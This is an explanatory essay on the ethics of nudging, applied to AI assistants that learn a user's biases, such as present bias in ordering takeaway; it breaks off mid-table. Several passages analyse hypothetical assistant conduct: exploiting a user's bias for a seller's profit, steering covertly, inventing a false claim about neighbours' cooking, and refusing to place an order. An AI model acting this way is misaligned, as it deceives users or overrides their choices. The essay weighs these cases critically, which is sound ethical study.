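# What the ethics of nudging can teach about AI assistants that model their users' biases

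## Nudges, cognitive biases and assistants that learn them

Nudging means influencing what people choose through the layout and wording of their options, while keeping every option open. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and governments soon adopted the idea. In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) describes a British government team that applied behavioural research to smoking, energy use and organ donation, and an American executive order directing agencies to consider regulating through warnings and default rules, which keep people free to choose.

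Economists and philosophers have argued for two decades about whether nudging is right. A government that wants to nudge usually has to use the same design for everyone, such as a single pension form. AI assistants add a new case, because an assistant that remembers past conversations can estimate the mistakes a particular person tends to make and fit its answers to those mistakes.

### Choice architecture and the pension default

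In the standard example, from Thaler and Sunstein's *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), the director of a cafeteria discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She can arrange the food to leave customers best off, at random, or to make them as fat as possible, but she has to arrange it somehow. Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to someone who has to choose. The director is a choice architect, as is anyone who writes a menu or designs a form.

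A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or significantly changing their costs. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) counts putting healthy dishes at eye level as a nudge, but not banning or taxing unhealthy ones.

Libertarian paternalism is the view that it is legitimate to steer people towards what is better for them, by their own judgment, if they stay free to choose otherwise. In his talk *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler (2008) also called it "one-click paternalism", because opting out should ideally take one click. The notion is very broad because any attempt to make people better off counts as paternalism. By Thaler's own example, a passer-by who gives you correct directions to the museum you asked about is a paternalist. Almost any useful answer from an assistant would then be paternalism too, so the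 label does little to settle which kinds of help are objectionable. The main disputes are about the means used and who decides what is "better".

The best-known nudge is a pension default. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement savings account that workers pay into from their wages. At one large health care and insurance company, new employees had to fill in a form or phone to join. In April 1998 the company began enrolling new employees automatically, at 3% of pay, unless they opted out. Madrian and Shea found in *The Power of Suggestion* (2000; journal version 2001) that participation among new hires rose from 49% to 86%.

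That famous pair of numbers understates the early effect. The 49% figure is for people the company had hired a year earlier, so they had had an extra year to join. When they had been in the job as briefly as the new hires, only 37% of them had joined. The gap shrinks with time because people under the old system keep signing up. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reports a gain of 50 to 67 percentage points after six months in the job and 31 to 34 points after three years. American law now requires most 401(k) plans set up after 2022 to enrol people automatically, according to *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (2023).

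The default brought in people who would have saved nothing, but it also led others to save less than they otherwise would have. Of the participants who joined under the new rule, 76% contributed exactly 3%, the default rate. Only about 10% of earlier joiners had picked that rate, and more than a third had picked 6%. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway at some other rate, but ended up at 3% because it was the default. They attribute this to inertia and to a tendency to read the default as advice from the company.

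### Present bias and the user who orders takeaway

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard of rationality. Choice architects can use a bias only because it is systematic, since they could not design around random errors. In the well-known case of framing, patients are far more likely to consent to a treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though each figure implies the other. *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents* (Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov, 2024) counts more than a hundred biases in the literature, and notes that people differ in which ones they have and that some researchers regard them as patterns in decision-making rather than errors.

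Take a user who resolves each morning to cook dinner and at ten at night orders takeaway. An economist would suspect present bias, which means giving immediate costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones, so that plans are reversed when the moment comes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, set out the usual formula. From the standpoint of any given moment, a course of action is worth

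U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the person's satisfaction (or, if negative, dissatisfaction) right now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the same for later periods. Delta (δ) measures ordinary patience. It is usually a little below 1, and it shrinks later values steadily the further off they are. Beta (β) shrinks all later values by the same factor, which is below 1 for a person with present bias and exactly 1 for a person without it.

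Noticeable impatience between today and tomorrow points to beta, because delta alone cannot explain it. If someone cared 1% less about each further day, the effect would compound so that they cared only 2.6% as much about a day one year away, and nobody is like that.

Some invented numbers illustrate the reversal. Suppose that, compared with cooking, takeaway brings 6 units of pleasure and relief at ten at night and 8 units of displeasure afterwards, from spending money, sleeping badly and letting vegetables go off in the fridge. Let beta be 0.6 and ignore delta. In the morning, both the pleasure and the displeasure are in the future, so beta discounts both. Takeaway is worth 0.6 × (6 − 8) = −1.2, and the user plans to cook. At ten, the pleasure is immediate, so beta discounts only the displeasure. Takeaway is now worth 6 − (0.6 × 8) = +1.2, and the user orders it, although their tastes haven't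 changed. Paying at the checkout doesn't prevent this, because the bias depends on the timing of satisfaction, not of payments. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that the pain of spending usually comes later, when the money is missing for something else.

The daily resolution is also a clue to how well the person understands their own bias. Someone who fully understood it (a "sophisticated" person, in this literature) would stop predicting a home-cooked dinner and might delete the delivery app, while a "naive" person would make the same forecast every morning. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that people who predict hundreds of times that they will start the diet tomorrow must be at least partly naive.

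An internality is a cost that a person's choice imposes on their own future self. The word is modeled on "externality", a cost that falls on other people. In the example, the internality is the 8 units, of which the user counts only 4.8 at ten o'clock.

Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, says that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". That standard is hard to apply to this user, who judges the takeaway differently in the morning and at ten o'clock. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the morning judgment. They would measure welfare with beta set to 1, which makes the takeaway a loss of 2 units. They grant that economists have no agreed criterion, and the user at ten o'clock might disagree with theirs.

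### What it means to model a user's biases

A bias model is an assistant's estimate of which biases a particular user has and how strong they are. It can be explicit, such as a beta of 0.6 for evening meals or a line in the assistant's memory file that reads "overspends at night". It can also be implicit. A system trained to predict what a user will accept may come to offer restaurants at 10 p.m. and recipes at noon because those offers succeeded, even if none of its components represents present bias. Such a system could affect the user in the same way as one with an explicit bias model.

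Assistants have plenty of data for learning a user's biases. Nallur and colleagues list how often someone checks social media, how quickly they answer messages, and which websites they visit. They describe a learning algorithm that tries out nudges at different times of day and keeps the ones that work, which is roughly what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls a hypernudge. They also suggest that a chatbot could vary the speed and content of its replies to exploit a bias. Their claim that a phone can already pick the right nudge "with a high degree of accuracy" deserves some caution, because theirs is a position paper with no experiment behind it, and they also report that researchers have no fixed method for determining an individual's biases. Beta is especially hard to determine, since a user who just loves takeaway would leave much the same order history.

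Steering is any deliberate influence on a user's choices, whether open or hidden, good or bad for the user. An assistant can steer in more ways than earlier choice architects could.

| Means | Cafeteria manager | Pension form | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Fruit before the desserts | Sequence of the funds | Recipe first, restaurants after it |
| Default | The side dish that comes with the meal | Enrolment at 3% of pay | A grocery basket ready for approval |
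| Framing | "Fresh today" | "Your employer adds 50 cents per dollar" | "$20 tonight" or "$100 a week" |
| Omission | Cake kept behind the counter | No mention of rival savings products | No mention of the restaurant still open |
| Timing | Opening hours | The first week in the job | A message at six, before the user is hungry |
| Tone | A smile at the till | Hardly any | Sympathy, teasing, mild disappointment |
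| Action on the user's behalf | None | Deduction from wages | Ordering the groceries, or the takeaway |

The manager arranges one counter for everyone in the queue, and most employees see the pension form only once. But an assistant can change everything in the right-hand column each evening for one person, based on what that person has just typed.

Some of these methods barely fit the definition of a nudge. If the user relies only on the assistant to find dinner, leaving a restaurant out of the answer almost amounts to removing it as an option. Cancelling the user's takeaway order would not be a nudge unless the user could restore it with a tap.

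Thaler insists that there is no neutral choice architecture. This is plainly true of the order in which an assistant presents options, since an assistant asked what to do about dinner has to mention something first. But the argument applies only to what nobody can avoid, and a developer can choose not to build or keep an estimate of the user's weaknesses.

### Informing, offsetting and exploiting

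If the assistant has correctly estimated that the user's beta is 0.6, it can use that estimate to inform the user. It might mention, at a calm moment, that the user planned to cook on twelve of the last fourteen days and did so on two. The assistant uses the bias model only to choose which fact to raise, and the user decides what to do about it.

It can also offset the bias, so that at ten the user chooses what they wanted in the morning. At ten the user prefers the takeaway by 1.2 units, so any immediate nuisance bigger than that reverses the decision. A few extra taps before the restaurant list might do it, or a message at six suggesting that the user put the rice on.

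It can also exploit the bias. At ten o'clock, this user will order as long as the later costs are below 10 units, because 6 − (0.6 × 10) = 0. The true costs are 8, so a delivery company with access to the estimate could add fees worth almost 2 units, time its offer for ten, and still make the sale. As the user would judge it in the morning, the loss would go from 2 units to nearly 4.

Knowledge of a bias can be used to help people or to exploit them. In Thaler's cafeteria example, once the head of a school cafeteria knows that the order of the food affects what children choose, she can feed them well, fatten them up, or give the best spots to whichever supplier pays the largest bribe. Competition will not reliably prevent exploitation. Sunstein argues that where exploiting errors is profitable, sellers who abstain can lose out to those who don't, and he cites credit cards, mobile phones and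 mortgages. He grants that markets also sell plenty of help with self-control, including apps, and that firms that harm their customers may lose them.

Informing and offsetting are harder to separate than they appear in the example. Sunstein classes warnings and reminders as "educative" nudges, alongside "architectural" nudges such as automatic enrolment. A reminder at six o'clock gives the user true information, and does so when it is most likely to change what happens at ten.

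### Personalising the choice and personalising the delivery

The 3% pension default was too low for people who would have picked 6%. Thaler and Sunstein accept that automatic enrolment may also hurt some workers who are badly short of cash. *Personalized nudging* (Mills, 2020, *Behavioural Public Policy*) starts from the problem that one nudge doesn't suit everyone, and distinguishes two things a choice architect can tailor to the individual. Choice personalisation tailors the option a person is steered towards, while delivery personalisation tailors the method of steering, such as a default, a social comparison or a warning.

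For the takeaway user, choice personalisation means working out whether cooking is the right target. A nurse who gets home at half past nine may do better with a cheap, decent takeaway, ordered before she is starving. With delivery personalisation, the assistant takes the target as settled and looks for what will move this user towards it. One person responds to a full grocery basket, another to hearing that the neighbours spend half as much on takeaways, and a third only to a blunt warning about their bank balance.

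A bias model mostly helps an assistant decide when and how to nudge. An assistant could infer from a beta of 0.6 that it should act before ten, and that a lecture on long-term health will probably achieve little at that hour. It could not infer that this user is better off cooking, because that depends on the user's working hours, money and tastes, and on whether their judgment in the morning should override their judgment in the evening. Mills argues that the data for personalised nudges need not be "big data", which seems right for nudges about dinner. But the easiest data to collect are about what worked, since the assistant gets a record every time the user taps a suggestion. It learns whether the user was glad they followed the suggestion the next day only if somebody asks.

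## The case for assistants that correct a user's biases

A single pension default can't suit every worker. Sunstein thinks AI could ease this problem, because a system with information about each person can tailor its suggestions. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he argues that such systems could save people money and time and protect their health and safety. He developed the idea at greater length in *Brave New World?* (2024) and defended it as a form of liberalism in *Liberal AI* (2026).

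Sunstein uses the term "choice engine" for a system that takes in facts about a person and recommends what to choose. Someone shopping for a laptop might ask for one that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge, and get back a short list. A shopping site with good filters already comes close to doing this. Sunstein also wants the engine to correct the shopper's mistakes, whether they come from missing information or bias.

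Sunstein's main example is buying a car. A fuel-efficient car may cost more to buy but much less over ten years, so a buyer with present bias can easily pick the wrong one. Sunstein cites an estimate by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues that buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car that saves them a dollar's worth of fuel. A choice engine could count fuel as part of the price and rank cars Good, Better and Best. He concedes that other studies find buyers paying close attention to fuel costs, and that present bias has to be "demonstrated, not simply asserted". So the size of the mistake is uncertain even for a purchase economists have studied for years.

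For a user who plans to cook but then orders takeaway, a choice engine would consider the next day's drawbacks when ranking the evening's options. At ten at night, it might rank cooking an omelette above ordering a curry, because the user would rank them that way in the morning.

### From a plain menu to a forbidden option

Choice engines can push harder or more gently. Sunstein describes the range using retirement plans, and the same grades apply to dinner.

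| Grade | Retirement plans | The user at ten at night |
|---|---|---|
| Not paternalistic | A menu of suitable plans | A list of recipes and open restaurants |
| Mildly paternalistic | Enrolment in a plan that suits the employee, who can easily switch | "Best for you: an omelette", with the restaurants one tap away |
| Moderately paternalistic | "Are you sure?" and extra clicks before a high-fee plan | "Are you sure?" and extra taps before the restaurants |
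| Highly paternalistic | No other plan allowed, or hardly any way to get one | The assistant refuses to order |

Sunstein gives no example of the mild grade, so the row for it is a guess at what he means. For the moderate grade, he draws on the debate about "dark patterns", design tricks that harm consumers, such as signing them up for a costly service they don't need. He calls the helpful equivalents "light patterns".

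Even the moderate grade barely fits the definition of a nudge, because it makes some options harder to choose and fails Thaler's one-click test. The extra taps are also a nuisance for everyone. The nurse who gets home at half past nine, and for whom takeaway really is the best dinner, would have to make them every night for no benefit.

The highest grade removes freedom of choice, so it isn't libertarian paternalism. Sunstein doesn't rule it out, because he considers freedom of choice "only a presumption", which large enough internalities could outweigh. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), he expects the case for bans and mandates to be stronger when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, and nudges to have the advantage over bans when people differ. If people are well informed and unbiased, and want different things, he thinks it makes sense to leave them alone. His case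 for choice engines therefore depends heavily on how much people differ and on how uniform nudges affect them.

### Three nudges that treated everyone alike

Sunstein begins *Brave New World?* with three findings about interventions that give everyone the same information. Two of them, on calorie labels and sugary drinks, suggest that a nudge can influence people who need no help but not those who do. In the third, people differed widely in how much they valued letters about their household energy use, and some would have paid not to get them.

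His evidence on calorie labels comes from the economist Linda Thunström, who ran a hypothetical restaurant experiment with 417 Americans. They saw pictures of two pasta dishes and picked a favourite. Everyone knew that one dish had 500 calories and the other 1,000, but only some learned which was which. The favourite was always the 1,000-calorie dish. Thunström then asked how much extra they would pay for it.

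Among people with high self-control over eating, those who got the calorie information would pay $4.43 extra for their favourite, compared with $6.70 for those who didn't. Among people with low self-control, those who got the information would pay $5.34 extra, compared with $5.15 for those who didn't, so the information didn't reduce what they would pay. People with low self-control were also somewhat more likely to expect the information to make them feel bad.

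Sunstein infers that in some populations calorie labels might make the people who need help "sad and ashamed" without changing what they eat, and might do harm overall. The experiment only partly supports this. The label didn't change the choices of the people it was meant to help. But the average participant would have paid 39 cents for the information, and people with high self-control tended to value it more, so it isn't clear that the label hurt those who didn't need it. The links between self-control and people's reactions were also weak (correlations of 0.12 to 0.14), and nobody ate or paid for a meal.

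The same data show how much targeting could add. Thunström added up what 388 participants would pay for the information, counting what people would pay to avoid it as negative, and got about $153. If everyone who disliked the label could have skipped it, the total would have been about $356. But this targeting only spares people a label that upsets them. Many of them would have low self-control and would still order the 1,000-calorie dish. To help them, a choice engine would need to find another intervention that works on them.

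The second study offered people real money. Home energy reports are letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. Allcott and Kessler (2016), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, studied about 10,000 gas customers in upstate New York who had received the reports for a winter. The customers then chose between cheques of various sizes, with or without a second year of reports. J-PAL, a research network, gives the example of a household that prefers four more reports and a $9 cheque to a $10 cheque alone. That household values the reports at $1 or more.

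On average, households valued a second year of letters at just under $3, but 34% valued them at zero or less. The letters cut energy bills, but households valued them at only about 54% of the money they saved. Allcott and Kessler attribute the difference to the burdens of saving energy, such as paying for insulation, sitting in a colder room, or feeling guilty. After counting these burdens, the cost of the letters, and the benefits to other people, they estimated a net gain of 49 cents per household. The usual method of evaluating such programmes leaves out the burdens on households and would have put the gain about six times too high.

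Allcott and Kessler also trained an algorithm to predict which households would produce the largest gains. In the working paper, sending the same number of letters to those households raised the total gain by more than 150%. In the published version (2019), they write that targeting would double it.

This is the best evidence of the three for Sunstein's proposal, but the algorithm did not need a model of people's biases. It learned from what people said the letters were worth to them after receiving them for a winter. An assistant could do much the same by asking users whether they want its reminders. Allcott and Kessler calculated that inertia would keep most households from signing up for the letters, so an opt-in offer would not have worked as well as a personalised default, which requires no sign-up.

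Third, Sunstein reports that graphic warnings on sugary drinks had a much smaller effect on people with self-control problems than on people without them, and that the average participant would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing the warnings. These results come from *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which also tested fuel economy labels on cars. Its main theoretical point is that the average effect of a nudge can be misleading, because welfare also depends on how widely people's mistakes vary.

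Suppose Ann drinks four more cans of soda a week than is best for her, and Ben drinks the right amount. If the harm from a mistake grows with its square, as in simple economic models, the total harm is 16. A warning label has no effect on Ann but scares Ben into drinking two cans fewer than is best for him. Average overconsumption falls from two cans to one, but total harm rises to 16 + 4 = 20 because the label changed only Ben's behavior. In an earlier draft, Allcott and colleagues found that both the drink labels and the car labels pushed people in the intended direction on average, and may still have lowered welfare for this reason.

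### How accurate the targeting has to be

If uniform nudges often reach the wrong people, a choice engine could do better by selecting whom to nudge. It will sometimes select the wrong people too, so we need to know how often it can do so and still improve on uniform nudges.

Suppose 40 out of 100 people have a bias and would each gain 5 from a nudge, while the other 60 don't have it and would each lose 2. Nudging everyone yields a net gain of (40 × 5) − (60 × 2) = 80.

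Now suppose an assistant guesses who has the bias and nudges only those people. Let *a* be its accuracy, the share of each group that it classifies correctly. It nudges 40*a* of the people with the bias, who gain 200*a* between them. It also nudges 60(1 − *a*) of the people without it, who lose 120(1 − *a*). The total is

200*a* − 120(1 − *a*) = 320*a* − 120

At 90% accuracy the total is 168, more than twice what the uniform nudge achieves. At 60% it is 72, so nudging everyone would work better. The two approaches produce the same total at 62.5% accuracy. Critics doubt that an assistant can tell a bias from a preference even that well.

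The break-even point depends on how much the nudge bothers people who don't need it. If the 60 unbiased people lost only 0.5 each, nudging everyone would yield 170, and targeting would have to be about 87% accurate to beat it. So a company can reasonably send a harmless reminder to everyone. Personalisation is worth more when the nudge annoys people, like the extra taps before the restaurant list.

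The two kinds of error are also unequal, since failing to nudge someone who has the bias forgoes a gain of 5, while nudging someone who doesn't have it causes a loss of only 2. The assistant should therefore nudge anyone whose chance of having the bias is above 2 in 7, or about 29%. At 60% accuracy, even the people it classifies as unbiased have a 31% chance of having it, which is why nudging everyone works better at that level. If its developers had measured how often it was wrong, the assistant could nudge everyone when its accuracy was too low, and never do worse than 80 on average.

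The example also assumes that the nudge works on the people who need it, but Thunström's study of calorie labels suggests that it might not. If the 40 biased people gained only 1 each, even identifying them perfectly would yield a total gain of only 40, and any accuracy below 75% would leave the group worse off than if the assistant had done nothing.

Sunstein acknowledges that choice engines can go wrong in several ways. An engine that uses only a few facts, such as age and income, would repeat the problems of uniform nudges. Language models show some human biases and may have others that nobody has identified yet. He also wants legal safeguards against designers who would profit from users' mistakes.

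### Whether choice architecture is inevitable

A critic might accept all these calculations and still say that an assistant shouldn't steer anyone. Sunstein, like Thaler, replies that steering can't be avoided. His 2016 book *The Ethics of Influence* argues that choice architecture and nudges are inevitable, so it is "pointless to wish them away". The philosopher Philipp Koralus disputes this, but in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) he lays out the argument using the pension form. An employer can make either joining or not joining the default, and both steer people. It can also make every worker answer the question before going on. This removes the default, but it forces people to deal with the question when they might have wanted to do something else, and the order of the answers could still influence what some of them choose.

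Koralus objects that many framings make little difference. Researchers have to work hard to find framing effects that are both systematic and large, which they wouldn't if such effects were everywhere. Some well-known effects also shrink with practice. Experienced traders, for example, show a weaker endowment effect, the tendency to demand more for something one owns than one would pay to get it. Koralus also cites Maximilian Maier and colleagues, who found no evidence that nudges work after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. If ten ways of wording a question lead to roughly the same answers, choosing one of them doesn't steer anyone.

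This seems right for many choices, but it doesn't rule out defaults. Automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees by more than chance or selective publication could plausibly explain. Koralus accepts that some defaults have to stay, because nobody has the attention to decide everything from scratch. The objection also weakens the case for fearing nudges, since they can't do much harm to autonomy if they have no effect.

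Koralus's other main objection is that an unplanned arrangement is not a designed one. Many old cities got their layout without a planner, as people built one house after another. He sees nothing to gain from calling that urban planning, or from calling the Amazon rainforest garden architecture. Sunstein does use "architecture" this broadly, and includes a gust of wind and a full moon. Choice architecture is inevitable in that sense, but it doesn't follow that a government has to have a team of psychologists designing its forms.

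Sunstein can reply that leaving an accidental arrangement in place is also a choice, and he doubts the distinction between acting and failing to act is coherent. Koralus answers that only a totalitarian government can do without this distinction, because a liberal government has to refrain from stopping many things.

In some ways the inevitability argument is stronger for an AI assistant than for a government. An assistant's answers always come in some order, and a spoken answer can only mention one thing at a time. The comparison with old cities also fits an assistant less well, because a company trained it, can measure what users do after each kind of answer, and can change the answers. Nobody may have intended the assistant to list restaurants before recipes at night. But once the company knows that this leads to more takeaway orders, keeping it that way is a decision, just as a council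 decides whether to straighten the crooked streets it inherited.

The argument is weaker in other ways. The cafeteria director can't ask every customer how to arrange the food, but an assistant can ask, "Do you want to cook or order in?" It can also follow a rule the user has set, such as listing the cheapest options first. Any order may influence the user a little, but steering means deliberate influence, and a company can avoid much of that.

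The inevitability argument does support a more modest conclusion. If the order of an answer will affect the user anyway, the company needs a reason to prefer an order that leaves the user worse off. This is a fair argument for mentioning the recipe first to someone who said that morning they wanted to cook.

### "As judged by themselves"

Even the modest conclusion assumes that somebody can say what would leave the user worse off. Sunstein's answer is that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), he turns this into a working rule that outsiders should treat each person as the best judge of their own well-being, to the extent that the person is adequately informed and sufficiently free of biases. To apply the rule, he suggests looking at what people choose when they know the facts and are paying attention, when they choose actively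 instead of accepting a default, and when they have the long run in mind.

These tests slightly favour the takeaway user's morning plan. The user knows how the last two weeks of dinners went and chooses actively both in the morning and at ten at night. Only the appeal to the long run clearly separates the two choices, and at ten the user might say that a pleasant evening after a hard day also matters.

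Sunstein admits that he is also making a philosophical assumption, that John is one person throughout his life and should care about all of it. If John sees the person he will be next year as someone else, he might not think it a mistake to neglect that person's interests. The assumption is easy to accept for dinner, where the two "selves" are about twelve hours apart.

Sunstein describes most nudges as "means paternalism", which helps people reach goals they already have. He compares them to a GPS device, which finds the route to a destination the driver has chosen. The comparison works well when the destination is clear. Sunstein discusses an example from the economist Douglas Bernheim, in which a woman called Norma prefers apples to pears but picks the box with the pear by mistake. Telling her which box has the apple doesn't interfere with her goals.

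But Sunstein points out that Norma probably wants the apple for some further reason, such as its taste or her health, and could be wrong about that too. Her reasons can be traced back until her goal is simply "a good life". Almost every choice is then a means, and an outsider could overrule nearly any of them while claiming to respect her goals. The takeaway user may likewise want a home-cooked dinner, a healthy week or an easy evening, and takeaway is a good means to the last of these. If the assistant settles on "healthy" without asking, it has chosen the user's goal as well as the means.

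Sunstein doesn't always defer to people's own judgment, either. He says outsiders may sometimes override even the goals people choose, for instance when those goals lead to an early death and bring too little in return. He urges great caution about this, and choosing dinner is far from such a case. Still, the exception matters for anyone who accepts choice engines because they are meant to follow the user's own judgment.

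Sunstein defers to people mostly because they know more about their own good than outsiders do. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill wrote that ordinary people, in judging their own good, have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else", while society has to rely on "general presumptions", which may be false, or true in general but wrong for a particular person. The economist Friedrich Hayek similarly based the case for liberty on outsiders' "irremediable ignorance" of most of what the chooser knows. Sunstein finds this plausible as a general rule, though he thinks behavioural research has given it "a real battering".

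On this reading, Mill's complaint applies more to uniform nudges than to personalised ones. A calorie label relies on a general presumption about what diners need, and Thunström's results show how badly that presumption can fit some of them. An assistant with a record of a user's last hundred dinners can rely less on such presumptions. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein argues that choice engines can help people overcome their biases while preserving their autonomy and respecting their dignity. He sees personalisation as a way to respect differences in what people care about.

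The argument that people should be free to choose because they know best gets weaker as the assistant's predictions improve. If an assistant could predict, 99 times out of 100, whether the user would regret tonight's order in the morning, that argument would give it little reason to keep the restaurants one tap away. If there were no other reason to let people choose, the assistant might as well refuse to order.

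To avoid that conclusion, Sunstein needs a reason for freedom that doesn't depend on who knows more. He mentions some, and quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who worries about what happens to people's self-respect when others manipulate their choices for their own good, even if the others are right. This is a reason to let users refuse the assistant's steering however good the assistant gets. But it is also a reason to object to the steering itself, since people can resent being managed even when they are free to refuse.

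Sunstein seems aware of the tension. He writes in *Liberal AI* that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic", a line Brendan McCord quotes in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*. McCord replies that Mill also valued choosing because it exercises a person's judgment, which an accurate recommendation can't do.

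## The objection that steering through biases bypasses judgment

Critics of nudging argue that people might reasonably resent having others manage their choices, mainly because some nudges bypass a person's judgment instead of informing it. The takeaway user might end up with the right dinner this way without ever having decided on it.

### Nudges that work better in the dark

*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) starts from a practical problem. If the cafeteria director tells students that she put the healthy food first so that they would take it, fewer of them may take it. Bovens thinks the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "typically work better in the dark". Researchers have since tested this prediction about disclosure, but his moral argument depends on why it might be true.

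Bovens gives the example of people who add an expensive radio when they buy a new car. If the dealer offered them the same radio a day later, they would never spend that much on it. Once someone points this out, they usually try to be consistent, either by refusing the radio or by deciding it's worth the money on both days. Bovens infers that they had been following a rule they don't accept. The timing of the offer caused the purchase, but they wouldn't give it as a reason for buying. He considers such actions less than fully autonomous.

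The same goes for a user who picks an omelette at ten at night because it came first in the list. Bovens applies his test even to people who nudge themselves. A dieter who moves the carrots to the front of the fridge has made an autonomous plan, but then takes the carrots because of where they are. Bovens finds little objectionable in this, so an action can fail his test without anyone having done wrong. He also worries less about nudges that counter weakness of will and help people do what they want overall than about nudges towards things they don't want.

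Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch take a harder line in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They define autonomy as the control people have over "their own evaluations and deliberation". A default that pushes people towards one option without persuading them reduces that control. They compare a law requiring seat belts, which they accept, with an imaginary scheme in which the government flashes "Brush your teeth!" on television too briefly for viewers to notice. Only the law restricts people's options, but drivers who buckle up to avoid a fine have considered the fine and made a choice, while viewers who brush their teeth because of the message haven't weighed anything. Hausman and Welch think the message may be the greater threat to liberty, broadly understood.

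This could reverse Sunstein's ranking of choice engines, in which refusing to order takeaway is the most paternalistic option. An open refusal would annoy the user, but it wouldn't bypass their judgment, and they could use another app. Comparing nudges to subliminal messages is a little unfair, because viewers can't detect a subliminal message, while a user can at least see that the recipe came first.

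Wilkinson, a political theorist who wrote about nudging for a London School of Economics blog, thinks only some nudges manipulate people. His water bill in New Zealand shows how much water an average family of each size uses. Some customers might cut down just to match the average, but Wilkinson responded by looking for a leak, which he found and stopped. The same comparison could influence one customer through social pressure and another through reasoning, so we can't tell from the technique alone whether a nudge manipulates.

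For Wilkinson, it also depends on what the nudger intends. An employer who enrols workers automatically, but is happy for those with good reasons to opt out, isn't trying to control them. An assistant's developer could apply this test by checking how the assistant responds when the user sees the recipe, thinks about it and orders a curry. If the system accepts that choice, it has left the decision to the user. A system trained to maximise home-cooked dinners would record the curry as a failure and try a stronger nudge the next night.

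### Three things people call autonomy

Defenders of nudging say it respects autonomy because people can still choose otherwise. Most nudges clearly do leave people that choice, but critics mean something different by autonomy. *Individual Autonomy and Public Deliberation in Behavioral Public Policy* notes that the field has no single definition of autonomy, and separates freedom of choice from agency and "self-constitution".

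It helps to ask separately whether the takeaway user has options, reasons for themselves, and acts on values they endorse, because the answers can differ. If the assistant silently puts the omelette first, the user keeps every option and gets the dinner they planned, but does less of the reasoning. If it offers a neutral list of recipes and restaurants, the user might do the reasoning but still order the curry and regret it. If it openly refuses to order takeaway, the user loses an option but knows what has happened.

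Hausman and Welch are mainly concerned with reasoning, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, require both reasoning and values. On their account, autonomous people can think through their choices, and identify with their goals and motives when they reflect on them. This reflection can be hypothetical, since nobody examines every motive before acting. That makes the standard realistic, but it also allows a possible defence of the silent list. The user might never think about why they chose the omelette, but if asked, they might well endorse wanting to cook, though probably not choosing the omelette because it was at the top.

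Susser and colleagues conclude that manipulation does some harm even when it helps people reach their own goals. They imagine someone who has struggled with a bad habit all their life and one day finds it gone. This person would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. A user who has cooked every night for two weeks without knowing why would be in a similar position. The harm seems real but small, and Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

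### Four ways to get the user to cook

Wilkinson admits that he has no complete test for manipulation, partly because philosophers don't fully understand what it is. The definitions they have proposed lead to different verdicts on four things the assistant might do:

- At lunchtime, it tells the user about their pattern of planning to cook and then ordering takeaway.
- At six, it reminds the user of the morning's resolution.
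- At ten, it lists home cooking above the restaurants without explaining why.
- At ten, it says that most of the neighbours cooked tonight. It has invented this, because this user tends to give in to social comparisons.

Suppose for now that the user, after thinking it over, would prefer to cook.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses in making decisions. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, since labels are open and help people make informed decisions, but they call it "plausibly manipulative" to put healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. The silent list is very similar to the cafeteria display. They treat deception as a kind of manipulation, so the invented comparison is clearly manipulative.

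The philosopher Robert Noggle argues in *Manipulation* (2025) that manipulation works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental state. His earlier article *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) applies this idea to nudges that draw attention to a fact, which are manipulative if they make the fact stand out more than its relevance to the decision justifies. Reminding the user of a real resolution is therefore not manipulative, unless the assistant emphasizes it so much that the user forgets how tired they are. The silent list is not manipulative either if cooking deserves first place, unless the user wrongly takes first place to mean "closest match to what you asked for". The invented comparison is manipulative because it gives the user a false belief.

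In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein calls a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The pattern and the reminder both give the user something to think about. The silent list is harder to classify, because it may work best on a user who doesn't think, and the answer depends largely on how much engagement counts as sufficient. This is awkward for Sunstein, because his choice engines produce ranked lists. He could avoid most of the problem by having the engine show how it ranked the options.

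Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, judges a statement by its effect on a person's choices and beliefs. He compares these with what the person would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have been given all the relevant information available and enough time to think. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move their choice further from what they would endorse under those conditions, and deceptive if it tends to do the same to their beliefs.

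Under this definition, even the invented comparison isn't manipulative if the user would endorse cooking, because it moves them towards the right choice. It is still deceptive, since it gives them a false belief about their neighbours, so Tarsney can condemn the lie itself but not its effect on the user's choice.

| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | Telling the user the pattern | Reminding them of the resolution | Silently listing cooking first | Inventing a comparison |
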